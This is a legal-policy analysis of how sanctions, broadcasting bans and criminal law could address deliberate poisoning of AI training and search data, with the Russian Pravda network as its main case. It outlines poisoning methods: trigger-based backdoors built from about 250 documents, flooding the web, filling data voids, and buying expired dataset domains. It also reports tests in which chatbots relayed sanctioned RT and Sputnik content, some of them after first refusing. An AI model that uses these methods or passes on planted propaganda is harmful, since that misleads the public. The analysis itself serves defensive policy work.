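# Legal and liability options against deliberate corruption of the public data that AI learns from

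## How public data is corrupted and whom the law could reach

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that their developers gather from the public web. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore try to influence what chatbots tell people, and researchers suspect pro-Russian operators of doing so on a large scale. Contamination, in this sense, is the deliberate placing of false, slanted or booby-trapped material in public sources so that AI systems take it in. (Machine-learning researchers also use the word for test questions that leak into training data, which is a separate problem.)

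Legislators have yet to write a law specifically against contaminating training data, so the debate is about laws made for other purposes. In *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bentzen (2025) warned that state and other actors can deliberately pollute training data, and pointed to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines. Other proposals draw on sanctions, criminal law, compensation for injury and copyright. Each of these laws covers particular people for particular acts, so whom they can reach depends largely on how a planted page gets from its publisher into a chatbot's answer.

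### From web page to answer

Training starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, crawls the web and shares the results with anyone who wants them. Each monthly release holds roughly two billion pages, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

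Developers then filter the pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, the source of most of the model's initial training text. The developers discarded pages full of repetition or stock spam phrases, deleted exact copies, and sorted the rest by topic and quality. In *CuraWeb* (2026), which documents a similar dataset, most of the cutting came from deleting exact copies, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. A blacklist of spam and adult sites then removed 2.3 billion more. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. A cleanly written false article can pass them all if its domain isn't blacklisted, and reworded copies of it won't be deleted as exact duplicates.

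During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the collected text well. What the model absorbed from a planted page is now only a slight influence on those numbers, and nobody can delete it like a file. According to DFRLab, only a complete and very expensive retraining removes it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists other remedies, including techniques for making a model unlearn specific material, but rates them immature and costly.

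A page in the crawl may not end up in the model. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, could complete known propaganda articles from their opening sentences. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages. But a model can also pick up a claim without being able to recite the page, so this result does not show that the model learned nothing from the site.

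With retrieval, by contrast, the chatbot turns the user's question into a web search, fetches some pages and composes its answer from them, so a page published this morning can affect an answer this afternoon. The provider can also react faster, by blocking the domain, but how much that helps is uncertain. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports a trial of a blocklist of 191 sites on Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The sites almost disappeared from the search results, but in a sample of only 34, the answers agreed with the contested claims about as often as before.

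Training and retrieval can start from the same copy of a page. OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search and lets website owners refuse either, but where an owner allows both, the company may use a single visit for both purposes. Yet a legal duty to vet training data does not cover pages that the chatbot fetches when someone asks a question, and a duty on search services does not cover what a model has already learned in training.

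### Backdoors, floods and data voids

Data poisoning is the technical term for corrupting training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the term "poisoning" is too broad on its own, because an attacker may corrupt the initial training text, the later examples that shape how a model responds, or the documents that a chatbot searches. Legal analysis also needs to be precise because the people who corrupt data differ in what they publish and what they intend.

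An attacker plants a backdoor by adding material to training data so that the model behaves normally until it meets a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. This is more like tampering with a machine than publishing. A backdoor may require very little material; DFRLab cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough. Hershkovitz stresses that a backdoor can lie dormant until a crisis, which leaves defenders unsure whether a model has been compromised.

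Flooding needs no trigger. The publisher puts out so much slanted text that models become more likely to repeat its claims. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, named this technique LLM grooming in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The group compares it with search engine optimisation, which tries to make pages rank well, and with a newer industry that tries to steer chatbots in the same way, and says only malign intent sets grooming apart. This makes a legal case difficult, because a lawyer would have to prove the intent, and harder still where the pages contain opinion or selective truth.

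A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so planted pages dominate search results. Someone can fill one without publishing a large number of pages or having access to a model's training. GDI gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russian state media reported as captured. Mainstream outlets had not covered the capture because, according to GDI, it had not happened. When GDI asked a model from the French company Mistral about it eight times, some answers presented the capture as fact and others reported no evidence of it.

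### The Pravda network

The main documented case is a group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network or Portal Kombat. VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. Starting from a single site aimed at France, VIGINUM used shared servers, templates and icons to identify at least 193 sites (*Portal Kombat*, 2024). The oldest dated from 2013 and carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the operators added sites for Russian speakers there, and in June 2023 they launched five for Western audiences, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. The sites produced nothing original and instead copied Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. They apparently used machine translation, since one article rendered the name of the French foreign minister,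 Catherine Colonna, as "The Column".

The five Western sites published 152,464 articles in under three months. They averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, and the French site drew only 10,700.

The Pravda network kept growing after it was exposed. *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), recorded a significant expansion within weeks. A year later the American Sunlight Project counted 97 distinct sites and estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate is rough because it scales up from ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, and one of them, in Serbian, supplied more than half the articles. It may well be too low, since the site aimed at the United States was outside the sample and published 3,474 articles in two days. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute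 for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put the total since 2014 at about six million articles. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that by spring 2026 the network was publishing in more than 80 languages on over 150 sites, even though the EU had sanctioned its operating company and the company's founder in 2025. Counts of sites differ partly because the operators keep creating and redirecting addresses.

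The Pravda network drew few readers. Its American site received 955 visits in December 2024, with an average stay of 29 seconds, and half of its 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch between output and readership that the most likely audience was automated. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and photographs overlapped other parts of the page, whereas RT runs polished sites for human readers. The timing also fitted, because the operators began building the sites a few months after the release of ChatGPT. DFRLab later noted that the English-language site offers crawlers a full directory of its pages, which makes bulk copying easy, though ordinary news sites publish such directories too. Common Crawl held 37 Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later.

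The American Sunlight Project named two other possible motives, which could coexist with grooming models. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people come across their claims somewhere, or to exploit people's tendency to believe what they have heard several times from apparently separate sources. Later findings give both some support. ISD identified 919 outside websites that had linked to the network's articles, and about four in five of the English-language pages it reviewed treated the articles as credible. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network*, a joint investigation with DFRLab, traced the material into Wikipedia. People can absorb the network's claims without visiting it, so low traffic does not show that the operators had given up on human readers. However, a contractor paid by the article would also leave much the same traces.

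EUvsDisinfo, the EU diplomatic service's project against disinformation, nonetheless states as fact that Moscow now also targets machines. The most direct statement of such an aim comes from John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. He told a conference there that the more diverse the information is, "the more it influences the training and the future AI", as quoted by The Decoder. His remark shows that the idea was circulating, but does not establish what the people behind the Pravda sites intended. Proof of intent would also not show how much chatbots were affected. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier audits suggested. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) traces exposure mainly to retrieval practices and finds large differences between languages.

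### From sponsor to user

A law against contamination could apply to any of several people involved, but the evidence may identify only some of them. In the Pravda case, the second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) identifies the contractor as TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-annexed Crimea, founded by Yevgeny Shevchenko. It does not identify a sponsoring state. VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb was working for someone else, but described the client as unknown. Shevchenko had also worked for an enterprise under the Crimean information ministry. The agency noted technical similarities with Inforos, a set of sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but could not formally confirm the link.

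Other firms keep such sites online, including the hosting company that rents out the server and the registrar that sells the domain name. VIGINUM found that the server for the five Western sites was in Russia, which puts the host out of most courts' reach. But the sites used ".com" addresses, and an American company, Verisign, runs the ".com" registry.

The keepers of public collections come next. Common Crawl archives pages without vouching for them. Wikipedia's volunteers can remove a bad source, but only if someone notices it. In December 2023, a user added two articles from the French Pravda site as sources for an entry on the Red Sea, one day after the entry first appeared. The model developer then decides which of the collected pages to train on, and the chatbot provider decides which pages the service may fetch and what the public sees. The developer and provider may be one company,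 as at OpenAI, or two, as when a firm builds its chatbot on a model it has bought or downloaded. Finally, the user may pass the chatbot's answer on, act on it, or be harmed by it.

In the Pravda case, the known contractor is the party most likely to have meant to deceive, but is in territory under Russian control, where European and American judgments have little force. The companies and volunteers those courts can reach handled the material but didn't write it, and often didn't know it was there.

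### Two cases and five answers

Two invented cases illustrate the legal differences. In Case A, a state's contractor publishes several hundred pages falsely claiming that a neighbouring government has secretly agreed to send conscripts to a foreign war. Chatbots repeat the claim, many people believe it, and no single person is injured. Something similar happened on 3 February 2026, when DFRLab found that twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels had spread an unsupported story that Ukraine's president had described the front as "catastrophic" in a call with the Belgian prime minister. The story came from the website of a local Belgian radio station that normally covers entertainment.

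In Case B, someone plants pages that give a dangerously high dose for a common medicine. A chatbot repeats the figure, and a reader takes that dose and is badly hurt. The nearest precedent in Hershkovitz is a 2018 research study on the blood thinner warfarin, in which small changes to the data misdirected a model for medical use, which is very different from a public chatbot. Case B has an identifiable victim and a measurable loss, but perhaps no identifiable culprit. In both cases, the chatbot may have learned the claim in training or fetched it while answering, and this difference can change who owes a duty.

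Governments have five competing options. They could punish the source through sanctions, prosecution or domain seizures, which puts the burden on the deceivers but requires finding and reaching them. They could require developers to screen what a model learns from, since screening is cheapest before training. They could impose duties on the answering service, which can block a bad source within hours and is the last to handle a claim before the public sees it. They could let victims sue, which would help the reader in Case B but probably nobody in Case A. Or they could add no new duty, on the grounds that requiring companies to remove falsehoods would also suppress lawful speech, that the measured harm does not yet justify it, and that companies already lose customers when their chatbots get things wrong.

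## Sanctions against those who plant the material and those who carry it

The EU has already sanctioned the people behind the Pravda network. One reason to use sanctions is that they need no trial. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adds a name to a list with a short statement of reasons, and companies in the EU must then stop supplying that person or firm with money or anything else of value. The target can challenge the listing in court, but it normally stays in force in the meantime. A prosecutor would need a defendant in court, and Yevgeny Shevchenko, who founded the Crimean company TigerWeb, is unlikely to travel to Paris for a trial.

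The EU and the United Kingdom have sanctioned those who plant the material. In June 2025 EU leaders condemned a Russian "hybrid campaign" of sabotage, cyber-attacks and information manipulation, and promised to use all available means to prevent and deter it, according to the preamble to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025). Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, is more concerned with the chatbots that pass the material on. The EU has banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik since 2022, and RSF argues that chatbots defeat the ban when they distribute those outlets' articles. If RSF is right, governments need no new law to act against the chatbot companies, which are far easier to find than Shevchenko.

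### Whom the EU can list, and what follows

The EU's rules date from 8 October 2024. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2024) binds the member states, and a companion law, Regulation 2024/2642, makes the financial measures binding on companies and individuals. To put someone on the sanctions list, the Council must point to one of several kinds of conduct, from sabotage and violent demonstrations to "information manipulation and interference". It must also connect that conduct to Russian government actions or policies that undermine or threaten democracy, stability or security, in the EU or elsewhere.

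The conduct is fairly easy to show, because supporting or facilitating the manipulation is enough. The Council doesn't have to prove that a claim was false, that anybody believed it or that a chatbot repeated it, so it can act while researchers still disagree about how well LLM grooming works. The required link to the Russian government is harder to establish, and it excludes contractors who flood the web for another government or a private client.

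A listed person may not enter the EU or travel through it, although a member state may still admit its own nationals. Banks and other holders must freeze whatever a listed person or firm owns in the EU. Nobody may make "funds or economic resources" available to that person or firm, directly or indirectly, though national authorities can allow exceptions for needs such as food, rent and lawyers' fees.

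A web company in Crimea may own nothing in the EU, so the ban on supplying it probably matters more than the freeze. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on Russian media, the European Commission interprets the same phrase in an older sanctions law, Regulation 269/2014, to cover internet services and content hosting that a listed outlet could use to obtain funds. If the same reading holds for the newer law, a German hosting company could not rent TigerWeb a server.

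In May 2025 the Council gave itself further powers to ban transactions with companies that provide technical help to people engaged in information manipulation, and transactions in equipment used for it, including the physical parts of digital networks. These bans could cover the Russian firm that hosts the Pravda sites, or its servers. The Council can also now forbid others to broadcast an outlet's content. Each power has its own list, separate from the one for asset freezes, and being on one list does not trigger the measures tied to the others.

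### TigerWeb, Shevchenko and Dougan

On 15 July 2025, the Council of the EU added nine people and six organisations to its asset-freeze list, including Shevchenko and TigerWeb. It gave its reasons in a few lines, describing TigerWeb as the operator of Portal Kombat, which spreads pro-Russian content aimed at several Western countries, and concluding that the company was involved in implementing Russian policy. It did not name the client that VIGINUM had been unable to identify.

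The EU then sanctioned John Mark Dougan, the American who had spoken in Moscow of influencing AI training, on 15 December 2025. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) describes him as a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016. The Council accuses him of running CopyCop, a network of fake news websites that imitate real media, and of supporting a Russian disinformation operation known as Storm-1516. The same decision also sanctioned commentators such as Jacques Baud, a former Swiss colonel, which brings the sanctions regime closer to punishing opinion.

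None of the entries for TigerWeb, Shevchenko and Dougan mentions the training of AI. Dougan's mentions deepfakes published on his sites, but not any effect on chatbots. The Council could therefore sanction the main suspects without deciding whether they had tried to contaminate training data or had succeeded. This is convenient for a government that wants to act quickly, but it makes the listings a weak precedent for action against contamination.

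The sanctions also came more slowly than the case for them suggests. VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, eight months before the regime existed, and the Council took another nine months to list TigerWeb. If the American Sunlight Project's rough estimate of the network's output is right, it published about five million articles in those seventeen months. Now that the regime exists, the next listing could come sooner, but every member state must still agree to it.

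### What the listings have changed

The sanctions did not stop the Pravda sites from publishing. In April 2026, nine months after the listing, DFRLab found that the sites were still putting out large amounts of material that people in the EU could easily open. The false story about Ukraine's president and the Belgian prime minister dates from February 2026. The sanctions may have slowed the network somewhat, but nobody has published a comparison of its output just before and just after July 2025.

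This is not very surprising, because the network depends little on Europe. Its operators copy and translate articles automatically, and the server that VIGINUM traced was in Russia. An asset freeze also doesn't require anyone to block a website. Even where EU law does require blocking, as with RT, member states and their internet providers have to carry it out. DFRLab found that several European providers blocked RT's main address, but a copy of the site, at an address RT had registered on 6 March 2022, still opened throughout the EU. Ukraine, the subject of much of the material, had not sanctioned TigerWeb or Shevchenko.

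The United Kingdom keeps its own sanctions list, and its listings have had more effect, though perhaps only briefly. The websites Euromore and Golos ceased regular operation after the UK listed them, but successor sites then appeared. The operators seem to have lost two established names and whatever standing those names had with readers and search engines. But changing names may even help them contaminate training data, because filters that rely on lists of known bad sites won't recognise a new address, and the old pages stay in the archives that developers use for training text.

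A listing could still give AI companies an official, public reason to drop a source, though so far they seem to have made little use of it. The July 2025 decision also listed the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation created by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. A year later the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and put questions based on them, in English, French and German, to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported that all five cited the foundation favourably. About half the answers rejected the claims in some way, but 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% dealt with the topic without telling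 the user that the source was under sanctions.

These figures come from questions built around the foundation's stories, so they are weak evidence of what most users see. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that only developers could use, and Mistral objected that a raw model differs from its finished assistant. Still, the foundation is about as easy to filter as a sanctioned source can be, because the Council's entry gives its website address. The entry for TigerWeb gives only the company's homepage and none of the Pravda addresses, so a developer who blocked every address on the list would still let the whole Pravda network through.

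### The ban on RT and Sputnik

A separate EU law on carrying certain outlets raises a different question for chatbots. Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014 forbids operators to broadcast content by the media companies listed in an annex to the regulation, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast. The EU's General Court upheld the ban in 2022 against a challenge by RT France. The ban first covered RT and Sputnik and has since grown to include the news agency RIA Novosti and the news site Lenta.

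In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commission interprets "broadcast" to mean passing on any type of content, even short news items, to an audience by any means, including online. The ban also applies to search engines, social media, hosting companies and caching services, which store copies of pages so that they load faster, and it still applies when an outlet sets up a new address. The Commission set out this view in 2022 and 2023, before the question of chatbots became pressing.

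The regulation does not define "operator", but the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the term broadly in Case C-67/25, *Ickeroth*. According to the Commission's summary of the ruling, an operator is anyone "directly or indirectly responsible for making available or transmitting that content to the public". A company can therefore no longer argue that the word means only broadcasters and telecoms firms. The activity need not be commercial, and the Court's reasoning extends to a website funded by donations. The definition applies regardless of how much of the content the person passes on, or for how long.

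The company behind a public chatbot very probably falls within that definition, because it decides what the service may fetch and delivers the result to the user. In the Commission's view, internet companies also cannot avoid the sanctions by citing their protection under EU law from any general duty to monitor what passes through their services, a defence they often raise. The regulation applies to American companies too, for any business they do wholly or partly in the EU.

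AI providers have a better defence in the regulation's exemption for people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaching it. A provider might rely on this if its chatbot picks up an RT article from an obscure copy of the site, but would find it much harder to do so if the chatbot opens RT's own pages on request.

### The RSF tests

RSF tested the second situation in June and August 2026 by asking six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other banned outlets. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied, according to The Insider, an investigative news site. They retrieved headlines, summarised articles at length and supplied links and word-for-word extracts, but did not consistently mention the sanctions. Google's Gemini and Mistral's assistant Vibe refused at first but complied when RSF repeated the request. Only Meta AI refused throughout.

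RSF takes Meta AI's refusal as proof that compliance is technically possible, which is true for requests that name a banned outlet. But a chatbot can recognise the name "Sputnik" in a question far more easily than it can recognise a Sputnik article on another website, and an earlier ISD audit found that some chatbots had trouble recognising such articles. The test also gives little indication of how often people come across such material without asking for it. This hardly matters legally, since the Court does not consider how much of the content an operator passes on.

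Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some of the chatbots produced their summaries after opening web pages that explicitly described the outlets as sanctioned, which weakens the companies' defence of ignorance. A court might hesitate to treat what a chatbot retrieved as something the company knew. But after RSF published its results, the companies could hardly say they had no reason to suspect a problem. OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would "look more closely" at them.

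RSF wants the Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act whether OpenAI is failing to prevent systemic disinformation risks in ChatGPT, and to open proceedings over the other chatbots. National authorities, however, enforce the broadcasting ban. The Commission last revised its guidance on the ban on 17 July 2026, between RSF's two rounds of tests, and the guidance does not mention chatbots or training. To act, a national authority would have to apply the general wording to each thing a chatbot does with a banned article.

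### Quoting, linking, summarising and training

Quoting comes closest to what the ban describes. A chatbot that supplies a user with passages from RT is distributing RT's content, whatever the technology. The provider would have a weak defence in saying that each answer goes to one person and so does not reach "the public", since the same is true of a video on a streaming site and the provider will give the passage to anyone who asks. Its better argument is the Commission's allowance for journalism, which lets other operators use extracts objectively to show their audience what kind of information the banned outlets put out. *EU RT and Sputnik takedown order to search engines and social media* contains the same allowance, with the same limit that nobody may use it to get round the ban. The provider has a fair case if its chatbot quotes two sentences from RT to explain a Russian claim and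 names the source as sanctioned state media, but a much weaker one if the chatbot recites the morning's RT headlines on request, because it is then delivering RT's news for it.

Links are nearly as risky. The Commission has long treated the ban as covering search engines, which mostly provide links. Links also bring readers to the outlets. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites, including RT and Sputnik, in the last three months of 2025, according to research reported by Espreso Global, though this was a small part of the larger outlets' traffic. But a link also lets a suspicious reader see where a claim comes from, so users would be worse off if providers responded to the ban by removing the links and keeping the claims.

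It is less clear whether the ban covers summaries. It is meant to protect the public from propaganda, and a full summary of an RT article conveys the propaganda about as well as the original. Yet the regulation forbids content "by" the listed companies, and a summary is in the chatbot's words. Newspapers also regularly report RT's claims without broadcasting RT. Because breaches carry penalties, a court would probably want a clear boundary, and it could plausibly base one on how closely a summary follows a particular article. Under that test, the article-by-article summaries that RSF obtained would likely breach the ban, but an answer that combines one RT claim with material from five other sources probably would not.

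Training seems to lie outside the ban. The Commission's definition requires an audience, and a developer who trains a model on an RT page doesn't show the page to anyone. The Commission also counts activities that are "instrumental" to distribution, so one could argue that training contributes to a later broadcast. DFRLab did get a Meta model to reproduce an RT article almost word for word, but the more natural breach there is the reproduction, not the training. If a model instead repeats an RT claim years later in other words, it isn't transmitting anything that a court could identify as RT's.

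The wording fits Common Crawl better than it fits the model developers. Common Crawl's public archive includes complete copies of banned outlets' pages, so it resembles the caching services that the Commission mentions. Under *Ickeroth*, being a non-profit is no defence. It is unclear, however, whether an American archive that gives its data away does business in the EU, and a regulator might hesitate to pursue an organisation on which many researchers depend.

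### Why TigerWeb is a different case

The broadcasting ban in Article 2f applies only to the outlets listed in its own annex. The Council put TigerWeb on the asset-freeze list of a different regime, so Article 2f does not prohibit a chatbot from quoting a Pravda page merely because TigerWeb runs the site.

The ban may still apply because of where the article came from. The Pravda sites publish no original articles. According to DFRLab, their five largest sources in March 2026 were the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, Lenta, the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. An RT article is still RT's content after it has been machine-translated and posted on a Pravda site. Campaigners already make a similar argument about social media. The fact-checking group Science Feedback concluded in *European Union*, its report on sanctioned outlets' presence on X, that hosting republished material breaches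 the sanctions even if someone has cut it or added a watermark.

The ban stops a chatbot provider from quoting a Pravda article copied from RT or RIA Novosti, but not one on the same site copied from TASS, which the EU has not sanctioned, or from an anonymous Telegram channel. To comply, the provider would have to trace each article to its origin, and the Pravda sites help the banned outlets mainly by carrying their articles under a different name. Blocking the whole network would be simpler and safer, but the ban doesn't require it.

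A regulator could also try to apply the freeze to a chatbot that cites Pravda pages. In 2024 the Commission took the view that showing a listed person's music or videos, even for free, can amount to giving that person an economic resource, because the exposure can bring in advertising money or sell recordings and concert tickets. The Commission was interpreting Regulation 269/2014, but the rules that apply to TigerWeb forbid the same thing in nearly the same words.

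I doubt it would succeed.

The Commission was writing about content that listed people had produced, and TigerWeb produces none. A financial benefit is also hard to show, because the network's sites draw too few visitors to earn much from advertising. A regulator would have to argue that TigerWeb's client pays for influence and that each citation by a chatbot helps TigerWeb win its next contract. That is possible, but nobody outside the arrangement knows how the client pays. The Foundation to Battle Injustice is a better target for this argument, because it publishes its own investigations and depends on being taken for a real human rights group. The regulator would still have to show how a mention in a chatbot's answer could lead to funds, goods or services. The Commission's opinion does not bind the courts, and *Ickeroth* concerned the broadcasting ban, not the freeze.

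The Council could settle the matter with a power it gave itself in May 2025, when it added a broadcasting ban to the sanctions regime that covers TigerWeb. The ban uses almost the same words as Article 2f and applies to outlets listed in Annex IV. The July 2025 decision added TigerWeb only to Annex I, the asset-freeze list. If the Council also added the company to Annex IV, chatbot providers could no longer quote or link to the Pravda sites in the EU, wherever the sites' articles came from, and the Court's broad definition of an operator would probably apply here too. To work in practice, the entry would have to name the sites or point to a list that is kept up to date, because the operators keep changing addresses.

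### Sanctions in Case A

In Case A, a state's contractor plants a false story that a neighbouring government is sending conscripts to a foreign war. If the state is Russia, the Council could list the contractor without showing that any chatbot repeated the story, whether or not the neighbour belongs to the EU. If it is any other state, the Council would need a legal basis other than this regime.

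Suppose the state is Russia and the listing takes nine months, as TigerWeb's did once the sanctions regime existed. By then, chatbots have been repeating the claim for most of a year. The contractor loses any European suppliers and cannot travel to the EU, but the pages stay online, and developers may already have trained new models on them.

Chatbot companies would have few new obligations. The contractor is not on the annex to Article 2f, so the companies could keep quoting its pages unless the text came from RT or another banned outlet. If the Council also placed the contractor on Annex IV, they would have to stop quoting and linking to the pages in the EU, which they could do within hours by blocking the addresses. But a model that had learned the story in training could still produce the claim that the conscripts were on their way, in its own words and without a source.

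## Prosecution, domain seizure and claims against states

Sanctions do not convict anyone of a crime or establish that a contractor's sponsor has broken international law. Prosecutors almost anywhere could charge an intruder who broke into a developer's servers and rewrote the training files. A contractor who leaves the same text on the web for the developer's crawler may change the model just as much, and the argument for going further than sanctions is that perhaps the law should treat the two alike. Criminal charges would let police seek arrests, evidence from abroad and the seizure of property. A finding that a state had acted unlawfully would let the victim respond in ways that international law normally forbids.

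### Computer crime and the open web

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation. Someone who publishes a page on their own website doesn't access anyone else's computer, so that offence doesn't fit. The Act's damage offence looks more promising because it covers anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or of a system, which fairly describes a backdoor. The cost of retraining a model would easily exceed $5,000, one of the thresholds for liability.

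Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, applied the Act to a hypothetical case close to contamination. A start-up trains a credit-scoring model on examples of behaviour that internet users submit and rate from risky to risk-averse. A group of teenagers submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders, all rated risk-averse. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, then gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers have planted a false correlation, much as an intruder might plant hidden code, but they have also used the system as the start-up invited them to. In that respect they resemble the gambler in *United States v. Kane*, who found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court declined to apply the Act to the gambler, who had not circumvented any security. Calo and colleagues concluded that a court could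 decide the teenagers' case either way.

A contractor like TigerWeb has a better defence than the teenagers, because they sent their pictures to the start-up, while a web publisher only supplies a page when a crawler requests it. The developer then chooses to train on the page, so it is hard to argue that the developer did not authorise what happened. American courts have applied the damage offence to people who swamped a business with emails and phone calls, and to someone who jammed a police radio system, but those defendants sent signals to unwilling victims.

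*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) also identified access and damage as the difficult points, and expected prosecutors to add wire fraud charges. But wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so the charge fits the teenagers better than a propagandist. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) predicted that courts would read the Act narrowly. A year later, the Supreme Court did so for the access offence in *Van Buren v. United States*. It ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. The ruling did not settle how far the damage offence extends.

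Prosecutors would have their best chance under the Act in Case B, where someone plants a page that gives a dangerous medicine dose, because courts have read the Act most broadly when public safety was at stake. But the reader's injury would not prove that anyone had damaged the chatbot provider's computers. An ordinary charge of causing injury would fit better, though the police would have to find the person who planted the page.

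European law leads to much the same result. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime and the EU's Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems both require states to punish illegal access and the unauthorised alteration or deletion of computer data. A contractor who writes new pages on a rented server does not alter anyone else's data. Both texts also cover seriously hindering a computer system by inputting data, but that offence is meant for attacks that stop a system working, and a chatbot that repeats a false story about conscripts is working normally.

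An attacker who breaks into the host of a public dataset and edits the files commits both illegal access and data interference, as does one who hijacks a news site's domain and plants text there. The prosecutor would not have to prove that a model learned the text, because the site's owner is already a victim.

However, attackers can often get the same result without breaking in. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites research showing that $60 would have been enough to poison portions of the datasets behind major AI models. The money would have bought expired domains to which the datasets still pointed, and anyone may buy an expired domain. A false edit to Wikipedia breaks the site's rules, but it isn't a break-in, because the site invites everyone to edit. An editor who carried on after a formal warning would be at more risk, because a US appeals court applied the Act to a company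 that kept using Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

A legislature could close this gap by making it a crime to publish material with intent to corrupt a model, but such a crime could easily be too broad. Calo and colleagues point out that a rule covering someone who defaces a stop sign to fool a driverless car may also cover someone who wears make-up to defeat facial recognition. The new offence could also cover artists who use Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters their pictures so that models trained on them learn the wrong associations. Limiting the offence to people who act for foreign states would avoid most of this overreach, and the United Kingdom already has an offence of that kind.

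### The British offence of foreign interference

The offence in section 13 of the *National Security Act 2023* has three elements: prohibited conduct, which includes making a misrepresentation; a link between that conduct and a foreign power; and intent to cause an "interference effect", or recklessness about causing one. Such effects include interfering with how people take part in a British election and prejudicing the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The maximum sentence is 14 years, and the offence applies to conduct anywhere in the world.

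A misrepresentation is a representation that a reasonable person would consider false or misleading in a way material to the interference effect, and that the defendant knows or intends to be so. The prosecution does not have to show that it fooled a human being, so a false article can qualify even if only crawlers ever open it. An accurate article can also qualify if a state's contractor publishes it on a site that poses as independent news, because the Act covers misrepresentation of a person's "identity or purpose". In the 2024 lecture *The Foreign Hand and Foreign Interference*, Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of these laws, said that search engine optimisation with misleading keywords and false edits to Wikipedia, two practices close to contamination, might well count.

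A backdoor is harder to fit into the definition. Its trigger may be a meaningless phrase, which a reasonable person would see as nonsense rather than a falsehood. Prosecutors could argue that the page is falsely presented as ordinary text, since a misrepresentation may be implied. The defence could answer that the Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers representations submitted to a machine "with or without human intervention", and that Parliament left those words out of the newer Act.

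The link to a foreign power is fairly easy to prove. Hall explained that the defendant need only intend to benefit a foreign power, even one that knows nothing about it. A prosecutor could therefore proceed against the operators of the Pravda network without identifying TigerWeb's client. But the same rule covers a British campaigner who uses misleading statistics to help Ukraine get weapons. Hall (2025), in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation*, singled out the possible effect on journalists and think tanks. The Attorney General must consent to each prosecution, but this does little to help people who want to know whether their work is legal.

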